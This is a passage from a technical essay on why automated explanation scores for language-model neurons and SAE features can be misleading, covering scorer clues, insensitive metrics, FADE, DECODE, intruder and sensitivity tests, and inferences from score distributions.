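TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution on positives and negatives, and 1 if no pattern of marks appears on both. Marking the negatives the same way as the positives would therefore keep every such rule at chance. The study proposed this remedy but did not build a test set with it.

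### Whether scorers use the clues

A clue distorts scores only if the scorer uses it. For each of three scorers, the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer on 16 stored items. These are 11 positives without a mark on the ninth token and 5 negatives with one. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the positives and rejected all 5 negatives, so the scorers do not seem to have followed the rule, though 16 items are too few to be sure. Their accuracy was slightly higher on features where counting marks worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have used the number of marks, or clear-cut features may just be easier to score.

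The study then had Jev simulate 49 features both on Neuronpedia's cropped passages and on ordinary web text cut at random points. Jev's average score was 0.478 on the cropped passages and 0.331 on the web text, and 44 of the features scored lower on the web text. The clue may not explain the whole drop, because the web passages were also longer and a larger share of them were random.

The order of the features changed less. Their ranks on the two sets correlated at 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the clue had reordered them. The test could have missed a moderate effect, since in simulated data it reliably detected distortion only when the clue made up about 70 per cent of the signal. On this evidence, cropped data are a poor basis for judging how good an explanation is, but may still be usable for comparing the explanations of two features.

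A shuffled-explanation control checks for clues more generally by giving the scorer another unit's explanation and leaving everything else the same. Any remaining score cannot come from the right explanation. On the 400 neurons, Jev's average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. On ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B's score for the 49 features fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The original scores, though low, therefore depend on the explanations.

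A low control score does not prove that clues other than the explanation contributed little to the original score. The study trained a small scorer on the cropped passages, and it reached 0.526 on new features. It kept 31 per cent of that score with shuffled explanations and 12 per cent with blank ones, which suggests that it relied mostly on the explanations. But an identical model trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83 per cent of the first scorer's result. Evidently a wrong or missing explanation can disrupt a scorer's use of other clues. Comparing the scorer with the best rule that ignores the explanation, on the same items, helps show how much of the score those clues could account for.

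### Measures that overlook broad explanations

Even a scorer that applies every explanation perfectly gives misleading results if the measure is insensitive to errors in the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels. Their Missing Labels Test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. Their Extra Labels Test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A measure passes if, in both tests, the damage lowers the score for more than 90 per cent of units.

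The table below shows how the same damage changes the scores of an explanation for an invented unit that fires on one token in a thousand. The undamaged explanation scores 1 on every measure. The last column gives the result for the real units in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled | Real units where doubling lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
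| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 53.7% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

Correlation, intersection over union, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve pass the Extra Labels Test. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, fail it. When a concept is rare, the false labels added by the test cover only a tiny part of the text where the unit is inactive, so the error rate on negatives barely changes.

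Scoring whole passages instead of tokens hardly helps to reveal that an explanation is too broad. In the invented case, only about 3 per cent of random 32-token negatives contain a false label, so an explanation twice as broad as it should be still gets a detection score of 0.98. An explanation that covers only half of what it should gets 0.75. With random negatives, detection scores therefore fall much less when an explanation is too broad than when it is too narrow.

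Correlation loses its advantage on OpenAI's mixture of top and random excerpts, where doubling the labels lowered the correlation for only 60 per cent of real units. If the invented unit fires five times in a scoring set of 640 tokens, slightly more than half of such sets would contain none of the false labels, and the overbroad explanation would keep its perfect score on them. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

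The main test used random false labels, but the errors in real overbroad explanations tend to be systematic. For instance, the explanation might be "animals" when the unit fires only on dogs. A version of the test that used real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

Sampling also affects how well a measure picks out the right explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known meanings, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and tested whether each measure ranked correct unit-explanation pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation scored 0.88, the best of any measure. With top and random sampling, its score fell to 0.66, slightly below recall.

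### How far the errors push scores down and up

For the GPT-2 XL neurons, we can estimate how much a mediocre scorer could be hiding. Suppose its predictions equal those of an ideal scorer plus errors that are unrelated to the unit's activity. The observed score $S$ is then the deserved score $Q$ multiplied by $\rho$, the correlation between the scorer's predictions and the ideal ones:

$$S = \rho\,Q$$

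GPT-4's average of 0.160 would correspond to a deserved score of 0.20 if $\rho$ were 0.8, and of 0.32 if it were 0.5. For the average explanation to deserve 0.8, $\rho$ would have to be as low as 0.2. That is hard to believe, because over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more and $S$ cannot exceed $\rho$. Those neurons may have had unusually concrete explanations, and GPT-4 may have applied vaguer ones less well. But even if $\rho$ were 0.5, the scorer would account for only 0.16 of the 0.84 gap between the average and a perfect score. Jev's result implies a loss of roughly 0.04 or more, if its lead is genuine.

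Faulty data can lower scores much further. When *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recomputed SAE activations on Neuronpedia's passages without the marker that opens each text, the median correlation with the stored activations was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included. GPT-2 Small gives the first position in a text an abnormally large internal vector, and without the marker a real word occupies that position. A perfect explanation tested against the faulty activations would have scored close to zero, and the researcher would have had no reason to suspect the software.

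The errors that raise scores are at least as large as the loss from a mediocre scorer. Jev's average was 0.15 higher on the cropped passages than on ordinary text, and an explanation twice as broad as it should be can get a nearly perfect score in detection with random negatives. (Even untrained networks can get high scores, as a later section discusses.) OpenAI's scoring sets also penalized broad explanations too little, and OpenAI had found that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. The typical GPT-2 XL neuron still scored poorly, and many of the same explanations would probably have scored even lower on ordinary text.

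## Telling the causes apart for a single unit

Several measures, each sensitive to a different error, can reveal more about the cause of a failure than one overall score.

### Four measures of one description

FADE, the evaluation method of Puri and colleagues, scores each description on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes and rates the texts used to compute the scores.

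Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough for a writer to produce text that activates the unit. The model writes texts containing the described concept, and the method compares the unit's activations on them, $a_c$, with its activations on random natural text, $a_n$. If $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the share of pairs in which the concept text activates the unit more strongly, then

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

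Clarity is 1 if every concept text activates the unit more than every random text does, and 0 if neither kind tends to activate it more. Because clarity takes an absolute value, a unit that is consistently less active on the concept also scores high, which allows for neurons that represent a concept by low activation.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text alone. The method takes passages from the top of the unit's activation range and from lower down, and the model rates the concept in each as absent, partly expressed or clearly expressed. The method then drops the partly expressed group and compares the other two.

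Purity uses the same ratings to test whether the strongest activations belong to the concept alone. Sort the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest. At position $j$ in the list, let $p_j$ be the share of passages so far that contain the concept, and $r_j$ the share of all concept passages found so far. Then

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Faithfulness measures the unit's effect on the output. The researchers scale the unit's activation up and down while the model writes, and measure how much more often the described concept appears than when the activation is zero. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons, so a low value is normal for a neuron and hardly counts against its description.

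An invented case illustrates the first three scores. The unit that fires on weekdays and chess openings has the description "days of the week". Of 100 rated passages, 20 mention a weekday, 20 a chess opening and 60 neither, and the two concepts activate the unit about equally strongly. Newly written texts about weekdays nearly always activate the unit more strongly than random text does, so clarity is close to 1. Among the natural passages, one that mentions a weekday activates it more strongly than all 60 that mention neither concept and, on average, half of the 20 that mention chess. That is 70 of the 80 passages without a weekday, which makes responsiveness 0.75. Only half of the most active passages mention a weekday, so purity is slightly above 0.5.

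A unit that responds to pets but is described as "dogs" would get the same three scores if half of its activity came from cats. High clarity with low purity shows that the description is incomplete. To find out whether the missing part is related to the part described, someone has to read the strongly activating passages that the description does not cover.

If the feature for "under someone's belt" is described only as "belt", clarity is low because a writer working from that description will produce texts about trousers and car seats, which do not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity stay high, presumably because ordinary text seldom mentions belts outside the expression. The table lists this and other patterns that Puri and colleagues illustrate.

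| Pattern | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Description is on the right subject but too general | "belt" |
| Low purity, although the description names the main concept | Description covers only part of the activity | Feature 7657, which the paper calls clearly polysemantic |
| Low responsiveness and purity | Description is so broad that it also fits passages with weak activation | Feature 10647 |
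| Reduced clarity and purity | Unit responds to the concept and to much unrelated text | Feature 1776, which fires on "each" and on many other general words |

If all three scores are low, the description is wrong, but the scores cannot show whether a correct one exists.

The "belt" pattern was common. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, which suggests that the features do have a pattern but their descriptions are imprecise. When the team replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with its own, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since the team had used FADE to improve its prompts.

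A high simulation score did not guarantee a good profile. Puri and colleagues took a random sample of Llama 3.1 8B neurons, with descriptions by Choi and colleagues, and compared it with the tenth of the sample whose descriptions had the highest simulation scores. The top tenth was only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity. Choi and colleagues had tuned their explainer on high-scoring examples, and Puri and colleagues suspect that this favoured clarity over responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. Rewriting a description until its simulation score rises may therefore leave it incomplete.

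All these scores still depend on the rating model and the sample of text. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating to 79 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing a concept. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the purity of one Pythia feature ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 across five samples of passages, although the explainer described the feature as some kind of formal or technical writing every time. One low purity value is therefore weak evidence that a unit is polysemantic.

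### Diagnosis by experts

In Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, a human expert makes the final diagnosis. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each describe an SAE feature. Each description gets a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score, which measures whether the description's vector is closer to the vectors of activating passages than to those of non-activating ones. The expert sees the descriptions and scores alongside 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the feature's activation range.

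The expert first looks for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Either description could look sound until the expert saw both. For the remaining features, the expert decides whether the descriptions match the passages. If they don't, the expert assigns a cause in the last stage. The explainers may have missed a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment, or a pattern in the context, such as topic or tone. If the expert finds no coherent pattern, they label the feature "noisy activation".

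The three experts' final totals for the 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B were as follows:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |

A classifier extended the experts' hand labels to the other features, so some totals are based on very few hand labels. Expert 1's total of 731 features with a missed context, for example, is based on two hand-labelled cases. One of the paper's authors later labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, and these labels served as a reference set. Claude Opus 4.8 also labelled these features, and the author read its reasons before choosing each label.

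The paper measures agreement with this reference using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each category equal weight. Hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is a hard test for the classifier because DECODE deliberately sends ambiguous features to the experts. Even so, these scores give no reason to trust the classifier's label for any particular feature.

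Agreement between pairs of experts, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect). Only 33 features had hand labels from more than one expert. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, the distinction that matters most when deciding whether a unit is interpretable.

Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that used only DECODE's automatic measures. Of the features that the reference set classed as noisy, the rule identified 10 per cent and labelled 58 per cent as well explained. The experts' sessions identified 67 to 87 per cent. The rule was lenient because, by default, a feature passed if its scores averaged at least 0.35, although guessing scores 0.5. A stricter cut-off might have identified more of the noisy features. The rule was better than the experts at recognising well-explained and arbitrarily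 split features. Over all five categories, its macro-F1 was 0.36, against 0.37 to 0.41 for a single expert's session.

### Whether "experts see no pattern" is enough

When an expert labels a unit's activation as noisy, the label still rests on a failure to find a pattern, as does the inference from a low score to an uninterpretable unit. The expert's failure is stronger evidence than the explainer's, because the expert has read three candidate descriptions and passages from the whole activation range. But in the last stage the experts spent only about a minute on each feature, and they couldn't test a guess by entering their own text, though one of them asked to.

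An expert can miss a pattern at first, as happened with feature 10361. The explainers suggested "missing", but the expert initially found few passages that fitted. On a closer look, the expert found the idea in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reclassified the feature as well explained. The same expert reversed two other judgements in this way.

Polysemantic features may also fall into the noisy category, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If a unit responded to five clear concepts, an expert reading 20 passages would see only about four for each concept, mixed together.

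Some patterns can't be seen in short passages, however long a person looks. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and researchers had suspected they were a by-product of training. But when the team removed these features' directions from the model's activity and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no such features appeared, so they seem to reflect something in the model.

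Other tests revealed a meaning for several of the frequently active features. In Gemma 2 2B, some track the distance from the last full stop, the last paragraph break or the start of the text. One sentence can describe such a pattern, but an excerpt from the middle of a document would show only unrelated words. In a late layer, 21 of these features mainly promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A few others have no readable pattern in the text or in the tokens they promote, but removing them changes how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens.

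In the strangest cases, a feature's meaning depends on the document. One pair of opposed features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one feature of a pair while the model wrote, then asked a language-model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was unsure in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. An expert who read one passage from each of 20 documents would probably label both features noisy.

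The study shows that a unit can have a clear function even when no short description of its input would score well. But these frequently active features are a special group. The team explained fewer than half of them and suspects that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features, so the study does not show that most of the roughly 7,000 "noisy" features in DECODE have a hidden role.

### Tests that need no description

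A judge can also look for a common pattern without putting it into words. In the intruder test of Paulo and Belrose, the judge reads five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the unit, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and the fifth does not. The test marks the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the fifth. The judge has to pick the odd one out, and guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

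The researchers took the test themselves on 56 SAE features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They were right 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent on the strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Results for single features are imprecise because they usually saw only 10 to 20 trials of each, which gives a standard error of 11 to 16 points if the true rate is 50 per cent.

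Claude Sonnet 3.5 also took the intruder test, and its accuracy on each feature correlated with human accuracy at 0.84, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores. This comparison favours the intruder test because people and Claude did the same task. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27 per cent, so a weak judge can make almost any unit look patternless. A variant that needs less compute replaces the judge with a small text-embedding model and measures whether activating excerpts resemble each other. It agreed less well with people, at 0.48, and was close to chance except on the strongest activations.

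If a unit does well on the intruder test but has a low explanation score, the description or the scorer is probably at fault. A poor result is more ambiguous, because the test penalises polysemantic units. Suppose a unit has $k$ equally frequent concepts. The judge recognises any two excerpts that share a concept, then guesses among the excerpts without a partner. With two concepts, the four activating excerpts split three to one half of the time, which leaves two candidates for the intruder. Otherwise the intruder is the only one without a partner, so the expected accuracy is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.75$. The same reasoning gives the other values:

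| Concepts ($k$) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.29 |

A unit that responds to ten concepts, all easy to name, would look almost as random as noise. Showing the judge more excerpts at once would make the concepts easier to spot, because each would then appear more than once.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the intruder test on a model that predicts protein structure. The model's input is a chain of amino acids, and public databases record what many positions in it do, so the team could check descriptions against independent facts. In an early pilot, every feature scored near chance, and so did 20 features already known to detect one amino acid each, with an accuracy of 0.17. The cause was a 16-token limit on the judge's answer. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased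 accuracy on those 20 features to 0.97. Without these known cases, the team could not have told a broken test from uninterpretable features.

As in fuzzing, the marks can reveal the answer. If excerpts are centred on the unit's peak but the intruder is marked at random positions, a rule based only on the marks finds the intruder 80 per cent of the time. Jedryszek and Crook gave the intruder a pattern of marks from a real activating excerpt, which reduced the rule's accuracy to chance. Paulo and Belrose marked random tokens, so the marks could also reveal the intruder in their test if they centred their excerpts.

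Even with this correction, the judge mostly detected which amino acids were marked. A rule that compared only the marked amino acids was right in 36 per cent of trials, and the judge was right in 34 per cent. In 150 trials the intruder had the same main amino acid as the other excerpts, and the judge did no better than guessing on these. An intruder test on text might likewise reward a repeated word without testing for the context in which the unit responds to it.

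One protein feature scored 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.5, but its description, zinc binding, held up. Among the two relevant amino acids, it fired on known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected by chance. A pass did not guarantee a correct description either. Of 16 passing features whose descriptions made a testable claim about context, five failed the check, though two of those had too few cases for a firm conclusion.

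Another test is to check whether new text of the same kind activates the unit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones, without first describing what the passages had in common. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

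On a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with an ordinary explanation-based score. Features with high sensitivity but low scores mostly looked interpretable when the team read their passages, so the team attributed the low scores to noise in the automated test. Of the 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts. People judged 79 per cent of the failed texts from high-scoring features to be indistinguishable from real activating passages, close to the 83 per cent for real passages. In those cases the problem seems to lie in the feature itself, because it responds to an arbitrary part of a concept.

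Sensitivity and the intruder test complement each other. A polysemantic unit could have high sensitivity and low intruder accuracy, because a writer can imitate passages on ten topics as easily as on one. A unit that fired on every text would have perfect sensitivity, so the sensitivity test also needs unrelated text on which the unit should stay inactive.

Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79 per cent of the sampled features, because they were too rare or because they stopped firing when their passages were shortened to ten tokens on either side. An explainer that reads only such shortened passages may never see the words that activated the unit.

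### An order of checks for one low-scoring unit

These methods suggest a sequence for investigating a single unit. It starts with faults that would invalidate every later result.

1. Run the excerpts through the model again, exactly as the explainer and scorer saw them. If the unit no longer fires, restore the missing context or text markers.
2. Score some units whose meaning is certain, and some shuffled explanations. The known units should score high and the shuffled explanations near chance.
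3. Score the unit's current description on several new samples, including ordinary text cut at random points. Go on if the average stays low.
4. Run an intruder test, with realistic marks on the intruder, and a sensitivity test with unrelated text as a control. A good result on either suggests that the unit has a pattern that the description misses.
5. Write new texts from the description, and read the strongly activating passages that it does not cover. Then narrow it, widen it or add a concept, and score the old and new versions on text that played no part in the revision.
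6. If the score is still low, use a stronger explainer that can test its own guesses. Give it passages from the whole activation range and from several kinds of text, and let it list more than one concept.
7. Check whether the activity depends on position in the text, and what changes in the output when the unit is amplified or removed.

The three invented units all scored 0.71, but these steps would separate them. For the clean unit, step 2 would expose the unreliable scorer, because the known units would also score well below 1. The two-concept unit would reach step 5, where passages about chess openings would show what to add to the explanation. The noisy unit would go through every step without its score improving, and only that would identify it.

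If a second search fails to raise the score, that is stronger evidence that the unit has no good short description when the two searches are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, 75 per cent of the low-scoring ones had no good short description if the explainer missed a third of those that existed. Among units that still scored low after a second, independent search that also missed a third, the figure would be 90 per cent. If both searches use the same excerpts, they will tend to miss the same patterns, so the second adds much less evidence.

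Some units stay undecided after all seven steps. A unit that responds to dozens of rare concepts is hard to tell from noise, because most of those concepts appear once or not at all in any manageable sample. If a judge reliably finds the intruder but no description scores well, the unit may have a pattern that people can recognise but not put into words, or the judge may be relying on a surface clue. If a unit has a known effect on the output but no readable pattern in its input, whether it is considered interpretable depends on whether an account of that effect counts as an explanation.

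## What the distribution of scores over a whole model can show

Running seven checks on each of 307,200 neurons is impractical, so researchers usually judge a whole model's interpretability from the distribution of its explanation scores, reporting the average or the share of units above a cut-off. Averaging over many units reduces the chance error in single scores, but it does not separate the three causes of a low score, because all three lower the average in the same way.

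### Two models with the same histogram

Imagine two models with equally many units, and an ideal scorer for both. In the noisy model, every explanation is the best that the permitted language allows. Each activation is a describable signal $c$ plus variation $n$ that no permitted explanation predicts. A unit scores $s$ when

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(n)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)} = \frac{1}{s^2} - 1$$

In the clean model, each unit responds to one concept with a short name, but its explanation names a broader category. If the category is rare, a unit that fires on a share $s^2$ of the category's occurrences scores about $s$.

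| Score | Noisy model: variance of noise relative to signal | Clean model: share of predicted firings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 64% |

Suppose a clean unit fires only on "Paris" but its explanation is "place names". If Paris makes up 1 per cent of the place names in the text, the unit scores 0.1. Every score between 0 and 1 can occur in either model, so any histogram of positive scores fits both. If the average score is 0.15, the average attainable score is 0.15 in the noisy model and 1 in the clean one. The clean model is an extreme case, but GPT-4's explanations did tend to be too broad.

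### A floor without a ceiling

A histogram does support one firm inference. Let $F_t$ be the share of units with a valid score of at least $t$, and $\pi_t$ the share whose attainable score is at least $t$. A valid score cannot exceed the attainable score, so

$$F_t \le \pi_t \le 1$$

In OpenAI's count, 0.33 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored at least 0.8. If those scores are valid, at least that share of the neurons can be explained at that level. The lower scores of the other neurons don't set an upper limit, so the published scores are consistent with any share from 0.33 to 100 per cent.

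The same reasoning gives a lower bound at every other cut-off, and later explanations can only raise these bounds. If a later explainer finds a valid explanation for a neuron that GPT-4 described badly, that neuron is added to the count, and no neuron is removed because a later explanation of it is worse. Two teams that explain the same model should therefore pool their results and keep the best validated explanation of each unit.

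The condition about validity matters a great deal because Huang and colleagues found high error rates. If only half of the high-scoring explanations deserve 0.8 on ordinary text, the floor drops to about 0.16 per cent. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play a causal role in how the model handles the concepts named, and found little or no evidence that they do. This does not change the floor, which concerns only how well an explanation predicts activity. OpenAI cautioned that a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the floor applies only to text like that in the scoring set.

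### Auditing a random sample of low scorers

A team can narrow the range from 0.33 to 100 per cent without re-explaining the whole model. It can draw a random sample of low-scoring units, search hard for a better explanation of each, and score the new explanations on text not used in the search.

Suppose, with invented results, that a team audits 200 of the roughly 306,200 GPT-2 XL neurons that scored below 0.8, and finds explanations that reach 0.8 for 24 of them. That is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of

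$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} = 0.12 \pm 0.045$$

The same search would then succeed for between 7.5 and 16.5 per cent of all the low scorers. Adding the original high scorers raises the lower bound for the whole model from 0.33 to about 7.8 per cent, a large change from studying only 200 neurons. The sample has to be random, because if the team had picked the 200 most promising neurons, its 24 successes could not be used to estimate the rate among the rest.

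The upper end of that interval limits only how many neurons this search would explain, since the search may have missed good explanations among the other 176. To put an upper limit on how many low scorers have a good explanation, the team needs the search's detection rate $d$, the share of units with a good explanation for which the search finds one. The share of low scorers that have a good explanation is then the share found divided by $d$.

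The team could estimate the detection rate $d$ on artificial units with known answers, as in the tests of SASC, where it was between 67 and 88 per cent. With a detection rate of two thirds, the estimate becomes 18 per cent, with an interval from 11 to 25. With a rate of one third, which may be closer to the truth for real neurons, it becomes 36 per cent, with an interval from 22 to 50. Auditing 800 neurons instead of 200 would halve the width of either interval, but it wouldn't help to determine which detection rate is right.

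Even if the team found no good explanation for any of the 200, its search might still be able to explain up to 1.5 per cent of low scorers (the one-sided 95 per cent limit). That is about 4,600 neurons, more than four times OpenAI's original count.

### How noise moves units across a cut-off

Random errors in individual scores tend to cancel in an average, but they inflate a count of units above a high cut-off. Far more units lie below the cut-off than above it, so the errors move more units above it than below it.

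Measurement error can greatly increase the number of high scores. Suppose the true scores of GPT-2 XL's explanations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Only about two of the 307,200 neurons would then have a true score of 0.8 or more. If measurement adds an independent error to each score with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 50 neurons would score at least 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 1,400 would, which is more than OpenAI reported.

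I would not conclude from this that OpenAI's thousand neurons were flukes. Correlations cannot exceed 1, the real distribution is unlikely to be normal, and some neurons, such as the one for days of the week, clearly have good explanations. But an error of 0.2 is plausible, since simulation scores in one of the reliability studies typically changed by 0.36 when a new set of passages was drawn. With little extra work, a team can get a more reliable minimum count of well-explained neurons by scoring the thousand explanations again on new text and counting only those that still pass.

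With a cut-off in the middle of the distribution, by contrast, noise can misclassify many units without changing the share that pass. If deserved scores and errors are normal and equally spread out, and the cut-off is at the mean, half the units pass with or without noise, but noise puts a quarter of all units on the wrong side. A stable count from run to run is therefore little evidence of which units belong in it.

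The amount of noise can also differ between models. If a team tests one model on ten excerpts per unit and another on a hundred, the first will have more units above a high cut-off even if the explanations are equally good.

### CLIP-Dissect's cut-off

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used a cut-off score to count the interpretable neurons in two image networks. Its method relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can measure how well any word fits any picture. The method compares each neuron's activations over a large set of images with CLIP's ratings of 20,000 common English words on the same images. The best-matching word becomes the neuron's label, and the strength of the match is its similarity score.

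To set the cut-off, Oikarinen and Weng rated the labels of 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in both networks. Two evaluators rated whether each label matched the ten images that most activated the neuron, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average rating over all neurons was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng then set the cut-off at 0.16, the lowest similarity score for which the neurons above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. By that standard, 69.7 per cent of the neurons in a ResNet-18 and 77.8 per cent in a ResNet-50 were interpretable. They conclude that the remaining 20 to 30 per cent "do not have a simple explanation for their functionality".

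The ratings do not support that conclusion. Neurons at or below the cut-off still averaged 0.53 on a scale that ends at 1, so at least 53 per cent of their ratings were "maybe" or "yes". In most cases, then, the label fitted a substantial part of the images. The similarity score does sort better labels from worse ones, as Oikarinen and Weng say, but that is a different task from finding neurons that no simple label could fit.

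The figure of 20 to 30 per cent also depends on the target of 0.75, for which the paper gives no independent reason. With a target of 0.65, every rated neuron would have passed, because the sample's average was higher than that.

The method is bad at finding some simple patterns. In a third network, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, a pattern the method missed entirely. Their case for calling a neuron uninterpretable is stronger when several explainers have failed on it. The method labelled one neuron "music", apparently wrongly, and neither human annotators nor a separate captioning model could find a clear concept for it.

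Errors in the other direction are just as likely. The evaluators saw only the ten most activating images. When the team sampled from the top 1 and top 5 per cent of activations, the images for even the most interpretable neurons often showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Some of the 70 to 78 per cent may therefore have passed only because the test covered such a narrow range of activations.

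The averages also imply that only about 58 per cent of the rated neurons were above the cut-off, well below the shares for the full networks. This is probably because the rated sample had the same number of neurons from each layer, whereas the later layers of these networks contain far more neurons than the early ones. Any share for a whole model depends on how its layers are weighted, so two papers can report different shares for the same network.

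### Mean scores as a test of an architecture

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that pushes a model's components to specialise. The team trained small language models on simple children's stories, with a loss that also counted the predictions a model makes when only the $k$ most relevant components of each layer stay active. After training, the model runs as an ordinary transformer.

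GPT-4o mini explained and scored every neuron using OpenAI's procedure. The mean explanation score was 0.46 for a self-ablated model with $k=2$ and 0.41 for an ordinary one. Ferrao and colleagues take this to suggest that the self-ablated model's neurons are more interpretable.

This comparison is better controlled than most, because the explainer, the scorer and the type of text were the same for both models. What it lacks is a reason to think that the pipeline served both equally well. By the split used earlier, the difference in average attainable score is

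$$\Delta\bar{A} = \Delta\bar{S} + \Delta\,\text{explanation gap} + \Delta\,\text{scorer error}$$

The advantage would vanish if the two unknown terms added up to just −0.05. An imbalance of that size is plausible, since changing the explainer moved average correlations by up to 0.07 in the experiments described earlier. It would arise if GPT-4o mini described the self-ablated neurons more completely than the other neurons, even though a more careful explainer could have described both kinds equally well.

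Another result in the paper makes a real difference more plausible. A separate method maps the tokens that activate each neuron. By this measure, neurons in the last four layers of the self-ablated model responded to between three and six kinds of token, against seven or eight in the baseline. Neurons that respond to fewer kinds of token should be easier to describe in one short phrase. But a baseline neuron that responds to eight kinds may only need a longer explanation, in which case the difference in scores depends on the limit on explanation length.

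Ferrao and colleagues scored only one self-ablated model. They report no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much scores vary between two ordinary models with different random starting weights. The self-ablated model was also worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct next token, was 6.66, against 5.73 for the baseline. The larger of two studies discussed below found that less accurate image networks tend to have units that are easier to interpret. A fairer baseline would therefore be an ordinary model with a perplexity of 6.66.

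The baseline model's mean score of 0.41 and GPT-2 XL's averages of 0.12 to 0.16 come from different text and different explainers, so the gap does not show that the baseline is almost three times as interpretable.

### Layers, model sizes and activation functions

OpenAI reported that its technique works poorly for larger models and suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. If so, a larger model could have a lower average score than a smaller one even if their comparable layers scored the same. Suppose that in every model the first 12 layers average 0.3 and all later ones average 0.1. A 12-layer model then averages 0.3 and a 48-layer model averages 0.15, although their first 12 layers have the same average. Comparing models layer by layer avoids this problem, but it requires deciding whether layer 12 of the 48-layer model corresponds to the smaller model's last layer, by position,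 or its third, by relative depth.

Within one model, the explainer, scorer and text are the same for every layer, so a fall in scores with depth means the pipeline does worse on later layers. It is less clear whether attainable scores fall too. The explainer sees only the text that activates a neuron. If late neurons have more to do with choosing the next token, as some late SAE features do, the explanation gap could widen with depth even though the neurons could be described just as well from other evidence.

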